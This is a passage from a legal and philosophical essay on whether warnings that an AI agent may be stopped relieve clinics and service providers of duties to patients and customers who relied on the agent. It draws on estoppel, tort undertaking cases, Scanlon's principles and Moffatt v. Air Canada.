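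The objection to enforcing the promise is that no promise was made. Lawyers call a promise illusory if its words leave the speaker free to do as he likes, and "we will confirm your scan unless we decide not to" seems to fit. Metzger and Phillips (1990), in *Promissory Estoppel and Reliance on Illusory Promises*, describe a 1955 Washington case, *Spooner v. Reserve Life Insurance Co.*, in which an insurer announced a bonus plan to attract and keep good sales agents. The bulletin described the bonus as voluntary and reserved the right to cut or end it "with or without notice". The agents sued when the company did not pay in full. The court held that there was no real promise to enforce, even though it thought the company had come close to fraud.

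The argument against reliance is that, even if there was a promise of some sort, nobody can reasonably rely on what they know can be withdrawn. This is appealing because, if the clinic must pay for not finishing even after telling the patient plainly that it might not, it is hard to see what else it could have told her. Such a clinic might well stop giving patients dates at all, which would make it harder for them to plan.

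Metzger and Phillips concede that a disclaimer has "much force" if the third party can notice and understand it. They make an exception where the promisor dictates the terms and the other person has little choice but to rely. A tenant cannot easily shop around for electricity, so an electricity company's disclaimer should count for less against her than a builder's disclaimer would against a firm looking for office space. On that view our two claimants have weak cases, because the patient had another slot and the exporter had a broker. A patient whose only clinic uses the agent for every booking would have a stronger case.

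*The Waning of Promissory Estoppel* reports that scholars are divided over whether liability comes from the promise or from the reliance. If it comes from the promise, the promise's own limits must count, including a reserved right to stop. If it comes from the reliance, the exact terms matter less than whether the message predictably led people to change their plans. *The Four Phases of Promissory Estoppel* identifies a phase in which courts recognised a duty to prevent foreseeable harm from reliance. A company that sends a date to a customer who is waiting for one can expect him to plan around it, even if a warning immediately follows.

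### Job offers that either side can end

At-will employment, which covers most American jobs, provides the best test of these arguments. The employer can dismiss the worker at any time without giving a reason, so a job offer is a promise the employer could lawfully end the day after the worker arrives.

In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist accepted a job at a clinic, gave notice at his old one and turned down another offer. The clinic then failed to get a satisfactory reference for him and hired somebody else. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that there was no contract, since both sides' promises were illusory, but it applied § 90 because the clinic had known he would have to resign to accept. The clinic objected that he could not recover for losing a job from which it could have dismissed him after a day. The court answered that he was entitled to assume he would get a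 good-faith chance to do the work.

A Florida appeals court took the opposite view in *Leonardi v. City of Hollywood* (1998), where a man had left his job for one the city then declined to give him. The court considered reliance on an offer of at-will employment unreasonable as a matter of law, because the employer can end such employment at any time.

The Florida reasoning goes too far, because it would make any reliance on an at-will job unreasonable. Most American workers could lose their jobs at any time, yet they sign leases and have children relying on those jobs, and they aren't all being unreasonable. Grouse's old job was probably at will too, but it still had value.

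*Ravelo v. County of Hawaii* (1983) is even closer to the third-party question. The county police accepted Mr Ravelo as a recruit, and he and his wife both quit their jobs and took their children out of private school. The county then withdrew, citing a rule that let it dismiss probationary officers without cause. Hawaii's Supreme Court revived the couple's claim under § 90 and expected any relief to extend to Mrs Ravelo, though the county had promised her nothing. So at least one court was willing to protect a third person who relied on a promise that the promisor could have ended at will.

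Many of these cases depend on whether the job ever began. In *Forrer v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1967), a man gave up farming and sold his farm stock at a loss because Sears promised him permanent employment. Sears dismissed him without cause within a year. He lost because the Wisconsin court treated "permanent" employment as employment at will, which Sears had given him. A federal appeals court made the distinction explicit in *Bower v. AT&T Technologies* (1988), reasoning that an employer who dismisses someone after a day has kept its promise, but one who never lets him start has not. The judges admitted that the practical difference might be small. The Minnesota court, however, thought § 90 might sometimes apply even after work had begun.

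If a court applied this to the exporter, he would have a fair claim had the freight company never put his papers in the agent's queue, because "We may stop the agent" suggests that the agent will at least start. His claim would be much weaker if the agent worked on the papers until Monday and someone then stopped it for a reason that came up that day, because the company would have made the honest start he relied on.

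But the rule that a fair start satisfies the promise suits jobs better than tasks with a single result at the end. A pharmacist dismissed after three months has three months' pay, while customs papers that are nine-tenths complete are worth nothing to the exporter on Tuesday. A half-finished filing may even leave the exporter worse off if it prevents the broker from submitting his own.

The job cases also differ from ours in what the claimants knew. Metzger and Phillips doubt that Forrer would have left his farm if Sears had told him plainly that it could dismiss him at any time. Claimants have done worse where the terms were clear. The insurance agents in *Spooner* had the bulletin in front of them. In *Smith v. Price's Creameries* (1982), a New Mexico couple put almost $99,000 into a milk distributorship under a contract that either side could end on 30 days' notice. The company ended it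 within seven months. The Smiths had known of the clause and could have shown it to a lawyer, and the court enforced it. They argued that the clause was unfair and did not rely on § 90, but a court would probably treat a warned exporter similarly. *Grouse* shows that a revocable promise can still protect someone, but not that the protection survives a clear warning.

### When relying pays

The claim that nobody reasonably relies on a revocable promise can be checked with some simple arithmetic. Suppose the exporter makes $1,000 on his shipment if the agent files the papers. Call this amount B. If he relies on the agent and someone stops it, he loses $600 in storage charges and penalties, which is L. The broker is reliable but expensive, and hiring him would leave the exporter with only $300, which is b. If p is the probability that someone stops the agent before it files, relying pays on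 average when

(1 − p)B − pL > b.

With these figures, relying is worthwhile when 1,000 − 1,600p is greater than 300, which means p must be below 700/1,600, or 0.4375. In general, the threshold is (B − b)/(B + L).

Even if the exporter believes there is a 40% chance of a stop, he does slightly better, on average, by turning the broker down. If the chance is 5%, relying is worth $920 on average, about three times what the broker offers. An exporter whom a $600 loss would ruin should be more careful, since he has to consider more than averages. Relying on a promise can therefore be reasonable even when you know it can be withdrawn, depending on how likely the withdrawal is and how much it would hurt.

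The warning does not help him with either. "May be stopped at any time" is equally true of an agent that people stop once in a thousand tasks and of one that the provider has already scheduled to switch off on Monday. The exporter has to guess p, and he will probably guess low, because so many services reserve the right to stop and seldom use it. The provider may have records that would give a much better estimate. If it knows that p is 0.9, relying will cost the exporter $440 on average, when he could have had $300 from the broker. In that case the warning has badly misled him, even though it is true.

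L depends partly on what happens after the stop. If a prompt call would let the exporter move the goods to cheaper storage and cut his loss to $200, the threshold rises from about 44% to 58%. If the call always came early enough for him to hire the broker on the same terms, a stop would leave him with $300, the same as he would have had without relying. Relying would then never leave him worse off, however often people stopped the agent. A company that wants customers to be able to rely on an interruptible agent can therefore help them a good deal by telling them quickly when it is stopped, without giving up any of its freedom to stop it.

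None of this proves that anyone owes the exporter money, since people who take sensible gambles normally bear their own losses. A defender of discharge would do better to drop the claim of unreasonable reliance and argue that the exporter accepted the risk. I find that argument much harder to answer, but it covers only the risk he had a fair chance to understand. He accepted that something might come up and force a stop, but it doesn't follow that he accepted one the provider had already planned, or a day of silence after it.

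### Scanlon's three principles

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to sort out which duties a warning can satisfy. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that the wrong of breaking a promise does not depend on a social convention of promising. It comes from more general principles about the expectations that people create in one another. Three of them matter here, in paraphrase:

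- **Due care.** You must take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what you will do, if you have good reason to believe that relying on them would cause significant loss.
- **Loss prevention.** If you have led someone, intentionally or negligently, to expect that you will do something, and have good reason to believe that they will suffer significant loss if you don't, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss.
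- **Fidelity.** If you have deliberately assured someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, and this is all clear between you, you must do it unless they release you or you have some special justification.

Only fidelity requires you to do what you promised, and the warning has the most effect on that duty. The clinic told the patient that it might not confirm her scan, so it never gave her the assurance that fidelity protects. On this principle, it never had a duty to complete the task that could have ended on Thursday. But if its message included "we will call you if we stop", it gave her a narrower assurance, and fidelity requires it to make that call.

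For due care, it matters whether the warning gave the patient an accurate idea of how likely the clinic was to finish. If the clinic expected to finish and told her honestly that it might not, it has probably done enough. But the same warning is not enough if the clinic knew that the provider meant to retire the agent on Wednesday, because "we may stop" left her believing the clinic might finish when there was almost no chance of that.

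Loss prevention is harder to satisfy in advance. Scanlon thought that a timely warning would often be enough, and a defender of discharge could say that the clinic gave one on Monday and that the patient got the only thing she expected, a chance of a scan. But by Thursday afternoon the clinic knows that nobody will confirm the scan, while she still thinks that somebody probably will. The clinic's message created that expectation, and she may be about to arrange a day off work because of it. Monday's warning could not correct it, since nobody knew then what would happen. The obvious reasonable step is to call her on Thursday.

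So an honest warning can satisfy due care and keep fidelity from applying to the scan, but the clinic may still have to tell the patient when it stops. The clinic could also warn her that it won't tell her. She would then know to check for herself, which helps if there is a number to call. Whether this second warning is enough seems to me to depend on how easily each of them could find out that the clinic had stopped, since the clinic can look at its own records while the patient would have to keep calling.

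### What the exporter could recover

If the exporter does have a claim, the amount depends on what the payment is supposed to achieve. Lon Fuller and William Perdue set out the standard distinction in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936). Reliance damages put someone back where he was before the promise. Expectation damages put him where he would have been if the other side had kept it. (Their third category, restitution, returns any benefit that he gave the promisor, and the exporter gave none.)

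The missed deadline left the exporter with a $600 loss. He would have made $300 if he had used the broker, and $1,000 if the agent had filed the papers.

| What the payment covers | Where it leaves him | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance: his expenses only | $0 | $600 |
| Reliance: his expenses and the lost chance to hire the broker | $300 | $900 |
| Expectation | $1,000 | $1,600 |

The chance the exporter gave up is part of his reliance, but courts have differed over whether such a loss can be recovered. Grouse could claim what he lost by quitting his job and declining the other offer. In 1982, an Indiana court awarded nothing to a woman who had quit her job for one at Pepsi, which backed out after learning that her boyfriend worked for Coca-Cola, because she had not proved expenses such as moving costs. The exporter can at least use the broker's quotation to show what he turned down.

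The warning weakens his claim to the $1,600 most. That sum would give him everything he could have received from an agent that nobody was allowed to stop, and nobody offered him such an agent. Metzger and Phillips observe that courts have often awarded expectation damages under § 90, but for illusory promises they favour reliance damages, which a court can calculate without deciding what the promise was worth.

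Even $900 is open to objection if the company must pay it after every stop, however clear the warning. The exporter would then end up with $1,000 if the agent finished and $300 if it did not, so he would turn down the broker at any value of p. Suppose p is 0.8 and he knows it. Relying on the agent is worth $440 to him on average, because the company covers his losses. But the company pays out $720 on average, so together they lose $280, whereas the exporter would have gained $300 by using the broker. A warning is useful partly because it lets people avoid such waste, and they have little reason to act on it if someone else always pays.

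The freight company can also argue from a comment to § 90, under which damages should not usually leave someone better off than performance of the promise would have. If the company promised only to file the papers unless it stopped the agent, it kept that promise when it stopped the agent, and performance left the exporter $600 worse off. On that reading, the company owes him nothing for the unfiled papers.

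A court that found this too harsh could reduce the award instead. Metzger and Phillips suggest setting damages in proportion to how much the promise caused the reliance, or to each side's fault. If a court attributed 60% of the exporter's $900 loss to the message and the rest to his own decision to take the risk, he would receive $540. Such percentages are bound to be rough, but § 90 lets a court limit the remedy.

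The company's argument from the comment does not defeat a claim that it failed to tell him it had stopped. Suppose it had also promised to tell him if it stopped. If it had kept that promise on Monday, he would have hired the broker and finished $300 up. He is $600 down, so the silence cost him $900, which equals his full reliance loss. He can claim that amount while accepting that the company had the right to stop and that he saw the warning.

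If nobody promised the exporter a call, the exporter would have to persuade a court to imply that promise. Courts sometimes do this. In *Drennan v. Star Paving Co.* (1958), the California Supreme Court held that a subcontractor's bid included an implied promise not to withdraw it while the main contractor was relying on it. If a message gives a customer a date and warns of a stop, implying a promise to tell him when the stop comes would be a smaller step.

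## Undertakings: starting to help and then stopping

Even if no court finds an express or implied promise to call in the message, the patient may still have a claim in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and other wrongs and doesn't depend on an agreement. American tort law seldom requires anyone to help a stranger. But a person who begins a protective service makes what lawyers call an undertaking, and he can owe a duty of care to the people who depend on it. That duty may extend to how he stops.

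### What the Restatements require

The rules are in five sections of the *Restatements* of tort law, the counterparts of the contract *Restatement*. The second *Restatement of Torts* dates from 1965 and the relevant volume of the third from 2012. In the table, the recipient is the person the helper serves.

| Section | Whom it protects | When the helper owes a duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Second, § 323 | The recipient | Carelessness increases the risk of physical harm, or the recipient comes to harm through relying on the service |
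| Second, § 324A | An outsider whom the service protects | Carelessness increases the risk, the recipient or the outsider relies on the service, or the helper has taken over a duty that the recipient owed to the outsider |
| Third, § 42 | The recipient | Carelessness raises the risk above what it would have been without the service, or someone relies on the helper to take care |
| Third, § 43 | An outsider whom the service protects | Either condition in § 42, or the helper has taken over the recipient's duty to the outsider |
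| Third, § 44 | A helpless person in danger | The helper takes charge of that person |

The clinic serves the patient, so her claim against it falls under § 323 or § 42. She is a third party to the service the provider supplies to the clinic, so she would have to bring a claim against the provider under § 324A or § 43.

Under an official comment to § 323, a helper may normally stop whenever he likes, even on a whim. But if he has made the other person worse off, either by increasing the danger or by leading her to pass up other help, he must stop in a way that leaves no unreasonable risk, or carry on until he can. Sections 42 and 43 have no separate rule for stopping, but they require reasonable care in conducting the service, which presumably includes how it ends.

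Under the more specific rule in Section 44, someone who picks up an unconscious man by the roadside may not leave him worse off than before. If the man is still in imminent danger of serious harm, the helper must also take reasonable care about that danger before leaving.

All five sections cover only physical harm, which excludes most of the exporter's losses, including storage charges and penalties. He might have a claim if he exports cut flowers and they rot in the warehouse, since § 324A covers property damage as well as bodily injury. The patient has a claim if the delay lets a treatable tumour grow, but she would have to prove that an earlier scan would have made a difference.

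### A watchman, a crossing guard and a lighthouse

The Erie Railroad employed a watchman at a busy crossing in Cleveland, although no law required one. One day he stayed in or beside his hut until it was too late to warn anybody, and a train hit a truck in which a gas company employee named Stewart was a passenger. Nobody had told Stewart about the watchman, but he knew the practice and took the man's absence from the road as a sign that it was safe to cross. In *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (Hickenlooper, 1930), a federal appeals court upheld Stewart's award. The railroad had led travellers to rely on the watchman, so it had to take reasonable care to warn them if it withdrew him. It could have ended the practice permanently by giving proper notice, but it would still have owed travellers whatever care the crossing needed.

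Judge Tuttle agreed with the result but thought the duty should not depend on what Stewart knew. The railroad couldn't tell which travellers had heard of the watchman, so it had to assume any of them might be relying on him. On this view, a clinic that stops the agent should call every patient with an open request, without first finding out who has given up another slot.

In *Erie R. v. Didsbury*, a year later, the railroad had posted the hours when a crossing gate was out of service, but there was evidence that the notice was practically illegible. The appeals court agreed that the judge was right to let the jury decide whether the railroad had been negligent.

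*Florence v. Goldberg* is closer to the patient's case because the injured boy's mother gave up an alternative. Six-year-old Darryle Davis had to cross a busy avenue in Brooklyn to get to school. His mother walked with him for the first two weeks of term and saw a crossing guard there every day. She then took a job and let him go alone. On 14 November 1967 the guard called in sick at 7.30 a.m. The police neither sent a replacement nor told the school, and a taxi hit the boy on his way home at midday, causing severe brain damage.

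In *Florence v. Goldberg* (Jasen, 1978), New York's highest court upheld the city's liability after a jury had held it 75% responsible. Nobody had promised the mother a guard, but she had watched the police provide one and had made her arrangements in reliance on that.

The police had reserved the right not to provide a guard. Under their internal rules, they were to cover the most dangerous crossings if they could not cover them all, and the city argued that this crossing wasn't among the most dangerous. Jasen accepted that a real shortage of officers could have excused the missing guard, but only if the police had told the school principal or taken some other suitable step. The mother had probably never read these rules, just as the patient has never read the clinic's contract with the provider. So a power to withdraw the guard could end the duty to provide one but leave a duty to tell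 somebody who could still protect the child.

In *Florence*, the police could have told the principal instead of calling every parent. That would have worked because an adult could still have met the boy at the crossing that day. A provider might similarly do enough by telling the clinic, if the clinic then has time to act. But a call on Thursday won't restore the patient's slot at the other hospital, so in her case the comment to § 323 may require more, such as having a receptionist finish the booking by hand.

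New York courts have since made claims like the Davis family's harder to win. A claimant now needs some direct contact with the city's staff. New York Civil Practice (2018) describes a case that failed for lack of it, even though a school bus had hit a child and the guard, as in the Davis case, had called in sick. A ruling summarised by New York Appellate Digest held that a guard's greetings to the children are not enough. The requirement applies to public bodies, and a private clinic that has messaged the patient would probably meet it anyway.

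A claim also fails if the claimant knew that the guard was absent. In *Rosado v Alhati* (2011), a father left his daughter in a cordoned-off play area near her school although he knew that the guard was not at his post. The court held that he had not justifiably relied on the city to provide a guard. But a patient who has read "we may stop" knows only that the agent could stop, not that it has, much like a parent who knows that guards sometimes fall ill.

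In October 1951 the tug *Navajo* ran aground on Chandeleur Island, and seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to its cargo of fertiliser. The companies involved blamed the Coast Guard, which they said had failed to check the island's lighthouse for over three weeks and had missed a loose connection. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States*, Frankfurter (1955), writing for five of the nine justices, held that the government could be liable if the companies proved this. The Coast Guard did not have to put a light on the island, but once sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take care to keep it working, to find out if it failed, and then to repair it or warn them that it was out.

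The four dissenters thought that the statute did not allow such claims. They also mentioned that the Coast Guard's published list of lights described this one as an "unwatched light". Navigators could have known from the list that the light might fail unnoticed, but not that it had failed that night. The majority did not discuss the list, so the case is only weak evidence that the duty to give specific notice survives a general warning.

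Frankfurter's requirement to find out about a failure helps the patient if the provider stops the agent without telling the clinic. A clinic that relies on someone else's software could arrange to be alerted when the software stops, and could hardly excuse not telling the patient by saying that it never checked.

### The fear of unlimited liability

The leading authority on the other side is *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co* (1928), the case of the warehouse that burned down because the hydrants had too little pressure. The owner sued the water company for negligence as well as under its contract with the city. Cardozo accepted that "the hand once set to a task may not always be withdrawn with impunity", but he distinguished between injuring someone and denying them a benefit. He thought that a surgeon who operates for free and forgets to sterilise his instruments injures the patient, whereas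 the water company had only failed to provide a benefit.

The warehouse owner argued that a company that had begun supplying water could not let the supply fail without reasonable notice. Cardozo rejected this because he saw no limit to such a duty. Under it, a coal dealer who failed to deliver to a shop would be liable to the shop's customers, and the water company, which charged $42.50 a year for each hydrant, would be liable if the whole city burned down.

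Jasen quoted this opinion in *Florence* and still ruled for the boy. The main difference between the cases is reliance. Darryle's mother had stopped walking him to school, whereas nothing in *Moch* suggests that the warehouse owner gave up anything, such as a water tank of his own, because of the hydrants.

The same court was less generous after the blackout of July 1977, which left most of New York City without power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, 77, had no running water because his building's pump was electric, so he went to the basement for water and fell on the dark stairs. Consolidated Edison, the electricity company, supplied his flat under a contract with him but lit the stairs under a contract with his landlord. A jury in another case had already found the company grossly negligent. Kaye (1985), in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co*, nevertheless held that it owed him no duty on the stairs.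 If he could sue, so could his guests, people making deliveries, and the customers of every darkened shop, and she saw no rational limit once the court extended the duty beyond the company's own customers.

Judge Meyer dissented, and Jasen joined him. Meyer objected that the majority had assumed liability would crush the company without requiring evidence. The company might be able to raise its rates or pay its shareholders less. He also thought it perverse that a company should be less liable the more people it injures.

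A provider of AI agents could make good use of *Strauss*. Suppose it charges 1,000 clinics $200 a month each, and each clinic has 30 patients with open requests when the provider stops the agent. If every patient recovers $500, the provider owes $15 million, more than six years of its revenue. But a provider that deliberately stops an agent can tell people beforehand, which Consolidated Edison could not do because it did not choose to cause a blackout. At one cent per text message, telling all 30,000 patients would cost $300. The fear of unlimited liability is a good reason not to make the provider pay for every unfinished task, but a much weaker reason to let it stop without telling anyone.

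New York's courts have not closed the door on outsiders altogether. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors, Inc* (2002), a woman slipped on ice in her employer's car park and sued the company that ploughed it. She lost, but the judges listed three situations in which a contractor can owe a duty to an outsider:

- the contractor carelessly creates a danger or makes one worse;
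- the outsider relies, to her detriment, on the contractor continuing to perform;
- the contractor has entirely taken over the other party's duty to keep the premises safe.

The court had recognised the last of these after a fan fell on a nurse in a hospital that had handed all its maintenance to one company. In 2011 it applied the same approach in *Lehman v North Greenwich Landscaping, LLC* and again found that a snow contractor owed no duty to people using the property.

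The patient's best argument against the provider is that she relied on the agent continuing to work, but she would have to show that she relied on the provider's service and not just on the clinic. If the agent left a half-made booking that stopped her from booking elsewhere, she could argue that the provider had made things worse. If the clinic had dismissed its booking staff and left booking entirely to the provider, she could compare herself to the nurse. But the third exception concerns the safety of premises, and a court might not extend it to appointments.

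### Can a clause in the contract cancel the duty?

The case against discharge is that an undertaking creates a duty because someone provides a service and others come to depend on it. The duty does not come from the contract between the clinic and the provider, so a termination clause in that contract cannot cancel it.

The railroad case supports this, because the railroad was already free to stop. It had no contract with Stewart, and no statute required a watchman. As far as travellers were concerned, it could dismiss the watchman at any time and for any reason, but it still had to warn them. A termination clause gives the provider no more freedom towards the patient than the railroad had towards Stewart.

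The provider can reply that the contract determines how much it undertook. In *Espinal*, the contractor had agreed to plough only after more than three inches of snow had fallen, and the owner remained responsible for checking for ice. The New York Court of Appeals relied on those terms in deciding that the contractor owed the woman no duty. Courts limit public undertakings in the same way. New York Appellate Digest reports that a city that provided a crossing guard at one intersection had no duty to provide one at another. The provider could say that it undertook to run the agent only until somebody stopped it, and that it did so.

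This is a fair answer to the claim that the provider had a duty to complete the task, but it is less convincing about the provider's duties when it stops. The Erie Railroad had never undertaken to announce that its watchman was absent, yet it had to do so because travellers had learned to rely on him. Even a clause stating that the provider will notify nobody might not protect it, since the patient may be relying on the service without knowing about the clause.

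The reply also helps the provider more than the clinic. The clinic's undertaking to the patient depends on how it dealt with her, and it told her that it would confirm her scan by Friday. If it also gave her the specific warning, it undertook less, because she knew the scan might go unconfirmed. A term in the clinic's contract with the provider could not limit her expectations, because she never saw it.

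A company's internal documents can also be used as evidence against it. Jasen used the police rules on replacing guards as evidence that the police had taken responsibility for the crossing. If the provider's operating manual requires staff to alert clinics before stopping the agent, a patient could use the manual to show that alerts were part of the service.

### Harming and ceasing to help

Cardozo's distinction between injuring people and denying them a benefit resembles the one moral philosophers draw between harming and failing to help. Most people think harming is worse. Withdrawing help is hard to classify because it often involves doing something, such as switching off a machine, but may only return a person to a danger they already faced.

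In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1993) proposed a test for cases in which withdrawing help is fatal. A person who withdraws his help kills if the help was complete, already working and able to continue without him. He lets die if it was still in progress and needed more from him. In one of McMahan's examples, a boy plugs a leaking dyke with his finger but eventually gives up and goes home, letting people die when the town floods. In another, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then kills people by removing the seal a year later.

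The agent in the patient's case is more like the boy. On Thursday it still has work to do on her request before she gets her scan, so by stopping it the clinic only ceases to help. If the agent had already confirmed the scan, and stopping it automatically cancelled all its bookings, the clinic would be taking away completed help and would be more like the worker who removed the seal.

But this covers only what the clinic did on Thursday. Suppose a repair crew had arrived at the dyke and the boy had sent them home, saying he had the leak under control. If he then leaves without calling them back, he withdraws his own help and also deprives the town of help it would otherwise have had. The clinic's message similarly led the patient to lose her other slot. The clinic's part in her loss is less direct, because she gave up the slot herself while the townspeople made no choice, but she gave it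 up because of what the clinic told her.

The distinction may also matter less than it seems to. McMahan ended the article by doubting that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. In a choice between killing one person and letting two die, he found it hard to believe that how one acts on a single occasion matters more than an entire human life. On this view, "we only stopped helping" is a weak defence for the clinic if stopping left the patient far worse off.

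### Worse off than what?

Deciding whether the clinic left the patient worse off requires a baseline. Suppose the other hospital would have scanned her on 10 June, and that after the agent stops she can't get a scan anywhere until 8 July.

One baseline is where she would be if the clinic had never begun. She would have kept her slot, so stopping has left her four weeks behind. The clinic might argue that it has not harmed her, because she would have had no scan from it then and has none now. (In *Suthers v. Amgen*, about a stopped drug trial, the judge also found the patients "no worse off".) But this argument removes the clinic's help from the comparison while keeping the effect of its message. Jasen made the comparison correctly in *Florence*, reasoning that without the guard the mother would have had to find someone to walk with her son.

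The other baseline is the alternative she gave up. It usually leads to the same answer, except when she had the alternative only because of the clinic. A second patient, for example, has no slot anywhere on Monday. The agent sends her referral to a regional waiting list and messages her that it will confirm her scan by Friday. On Tuesday the other hospital finds her on the list and offers her 10 June, which she declines because of the message. A third patient never has another slot to give up.

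| Patient | Scan if the clinic had never begun | Scan if she had taken the alternative | Scan after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already held the other slot | 10 June | 10 June | 8 July |
| Got the offer through the clinic's referral | 8 July | 10 June | 8 July |
| Had no other slot | 8 July | No alternative | 8 July |

For the second patient, the baselines differ by four weeks. The clinic can argue that she is no worse off than if it had ignored her, and that it would be odd to hold it liable for the loss of an opportunity it created. This argument has some force, because people might hesitate to help if every partial success exposed them to a claim. But the referral was finished and no longer depended on the agent. She could have accepted the resulting offer and been scanned on 10 June, and the clinic's message led her to decline it. The comment to § 323 also counts a lost opportunity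 to get other help as a way of being worse off, and does not limit this to opportunities from a particular source.

The alternative she gave up therefore seems the better baseline for someone who has relied, but it has to reflect how good that alternative was. If the other hospital cancels one scan in five, she gave up an 80% chance of being scanned on 10 June, and a court might reduce her damages to match. A warning in the original message would not change any of the dates in the table, though it would make her more responsible for her choice.

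The third patient has lost nothing on either baseline. She is disappointed, and the clinic may have treated her badly by leaving her to wait until Friday, but its message did not cause her to miss another scan. Any complaint she has must rest on the message as a promise, or on what the clinic owes her as its patient.

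## Notice: when the person who relied counts as told

A warning can weaken a claim in contract, estoppel or tort, but only if it counts as a warning to the person making the claim. The company wants the warning to make the patient or the exporter bear the loss, so it should have given them a fair chance to avoid that loss. Five conditions follow from this:

- the disclosure reached the person who relied, and not only the principal;
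- it came before they relied;
- it was specific about what might stop and when;
- they understood it;
- they had an alternative to turn to.

Courts do not apply these as a single test, though most of them turn up in the cases.

### Reaching the right person

The termination clause in the provider's contract gives notice to the clinic but not to the patient. Notice to the clinic helps the patient only if the clinic acts on it, as the school principal could have done for Darryle Davis.

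A notice that the person could have found but didn't is a harder case. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while on Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the site, which gave the airline's actual policy that passengers could not claim the reduced fare after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week, and spent months asking for the money.

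*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, treated a chatbot's wrong answer about airline policy as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people, but Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected this because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt had no way of knowing which was right, and Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

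Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to be $10 short.)

This decision offers only limited guidance. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The airline never produced the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they could have protected it. The chatbot also misstated an existing policy, whereas the clinic's message about Friday may have been accurate on Monday.

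The reasoning about where a customer has to look still seems right, and it weighs heavily against treating the clinic's general terms as notice. Air Canada's real policy was one click away from the chatbot's answer, but the patient would have had to go back to terms she accepted months earlier, and a message with a date in it gave her no reason to do so.

### Timing and wording

A warning on Wednesday comes too late to affect the patient's decision to give up the other slot. It can still affect later decisions, such as whether to take a day off work, so one has to judge the timing separately for each thing she gives up. A warning can also come too early, because few people who get a message from a clinic will remember a box they ticked when they opened an account.

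The patient needs to learn from the notice what may stop, by when, and what she will be left without. She could easily take "We may interrupt or withdraw automated services" to mean that the website will be down for an hour. The notice doesn't have to list every possible cause, since nobody can foresee them all and it makes little difference to her whether a software fault or a government order stops the agent. But if the company plans the stop, it knows the date and can include it.

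### Whether anyone reads it

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could agree to its privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. All of them then saw the terms of service, which take about 15 to 17 minutes to read at an average speed. They spent 51 seconds on average, and half of them spent 14 seconds or less. Although the terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, 93% agreed to them, and 98% missed both this clause and another about sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency.

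*Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) describes a second experiment, with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, in which the terms had users give up a kidney instead of a child. 77.6% skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted the terms. Only four people mentioned the kidney when the researchers asked about their concerns.

These figures may overstate how little people notice. Someone who saw the kidney clause and took it for a joke might not have mentioned it. The participants in the second experiment also thought they were reviewing a website before its launch, and the researchers had told them their accounts could be deleted afterwards. They had less reason to pay attention than a patient waiting for a scan does.

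Even so, a clinic would be unwise to assume that patients have read its general terms. Obar (2016), writing to Canada's privacy commissioner about the first experiment, argued that making such documents shorter or simpler would not be enough, because people sign up to do something other than read them. If so, the best place for a warning is inside something they want to read. The patient will probably read a short message that gives the date of her answer, though neither experiment tested a warning placed in such a message.

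If the law requires the patient to have actually understood the warning, the clinic can never be sure whether she counts as told. Courts often require only that she should have understood it, which can be harsh. A footnote to the Supreme Court of California's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963) describes a man who signed a hospital's release form while in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. The jury decided that he knew, or should have known, what the form meant. It would be fairer to let the clinic rely on words that most patients would understand, unless it has reason to think that this patient won't. For example, a warning in English would not be enough if her file shows that she needs an interpreter.

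### An alternative to turn to

A patient whose only clinic uses the agent for every booking has nothing else to turn to, however clear the warning.

Someone who thinks disclosure ends the clinic's duties could object that this has nothing to do with notice, because the clinic told that patient exactly what it told everyone else. It did, but that shows only that she knew the agent could be stopped. It is hard to see how a warning she could not act on would justify making her bear the loss. The clinic can solve the problem by supplying an alternative itself, preferably one that doesn't depend on the agent it has stopped.

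The table applies the five conditions to the four versions of the clinic's disclosure.

| Version | Reached her? | In time? | Specific? | Understood? | Alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract only | No | No | No | No | The other slot, but she had no reason to keep it |
| General terms | Only in form | Yes, but months too early to be much use | No | Probably not | The other slot, but she had little reason to keep it |
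| Specific warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | The other slot |
| Warning plus alternative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | The other slot, and the telephone number if somebody answers |

The clause in the contract does not weaken the patient's claims in estoppel and tort, and the general terms barely weaken them. The specific warning probably meets all five conditions if she still has another slot when she reads it. If she has no other slot, she also needs the telephone number.

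### A disclaimer the buyer had seen

Even a notice that the person has read and understood may not protect the company that gave it. Jean Smith wanted to buy a modest house in Norwich and applied to the Abbey National Building Society for a mortgage. The law required the lender to obtain a valuation, so it hired a firm of surveyors, Eric S Bush, and Smith paid the lender £36.89 towards the cost. The application form she signed included a disclaimer of the surveyors' responsibility to her, and her copy of their report repeated it in red lettering.

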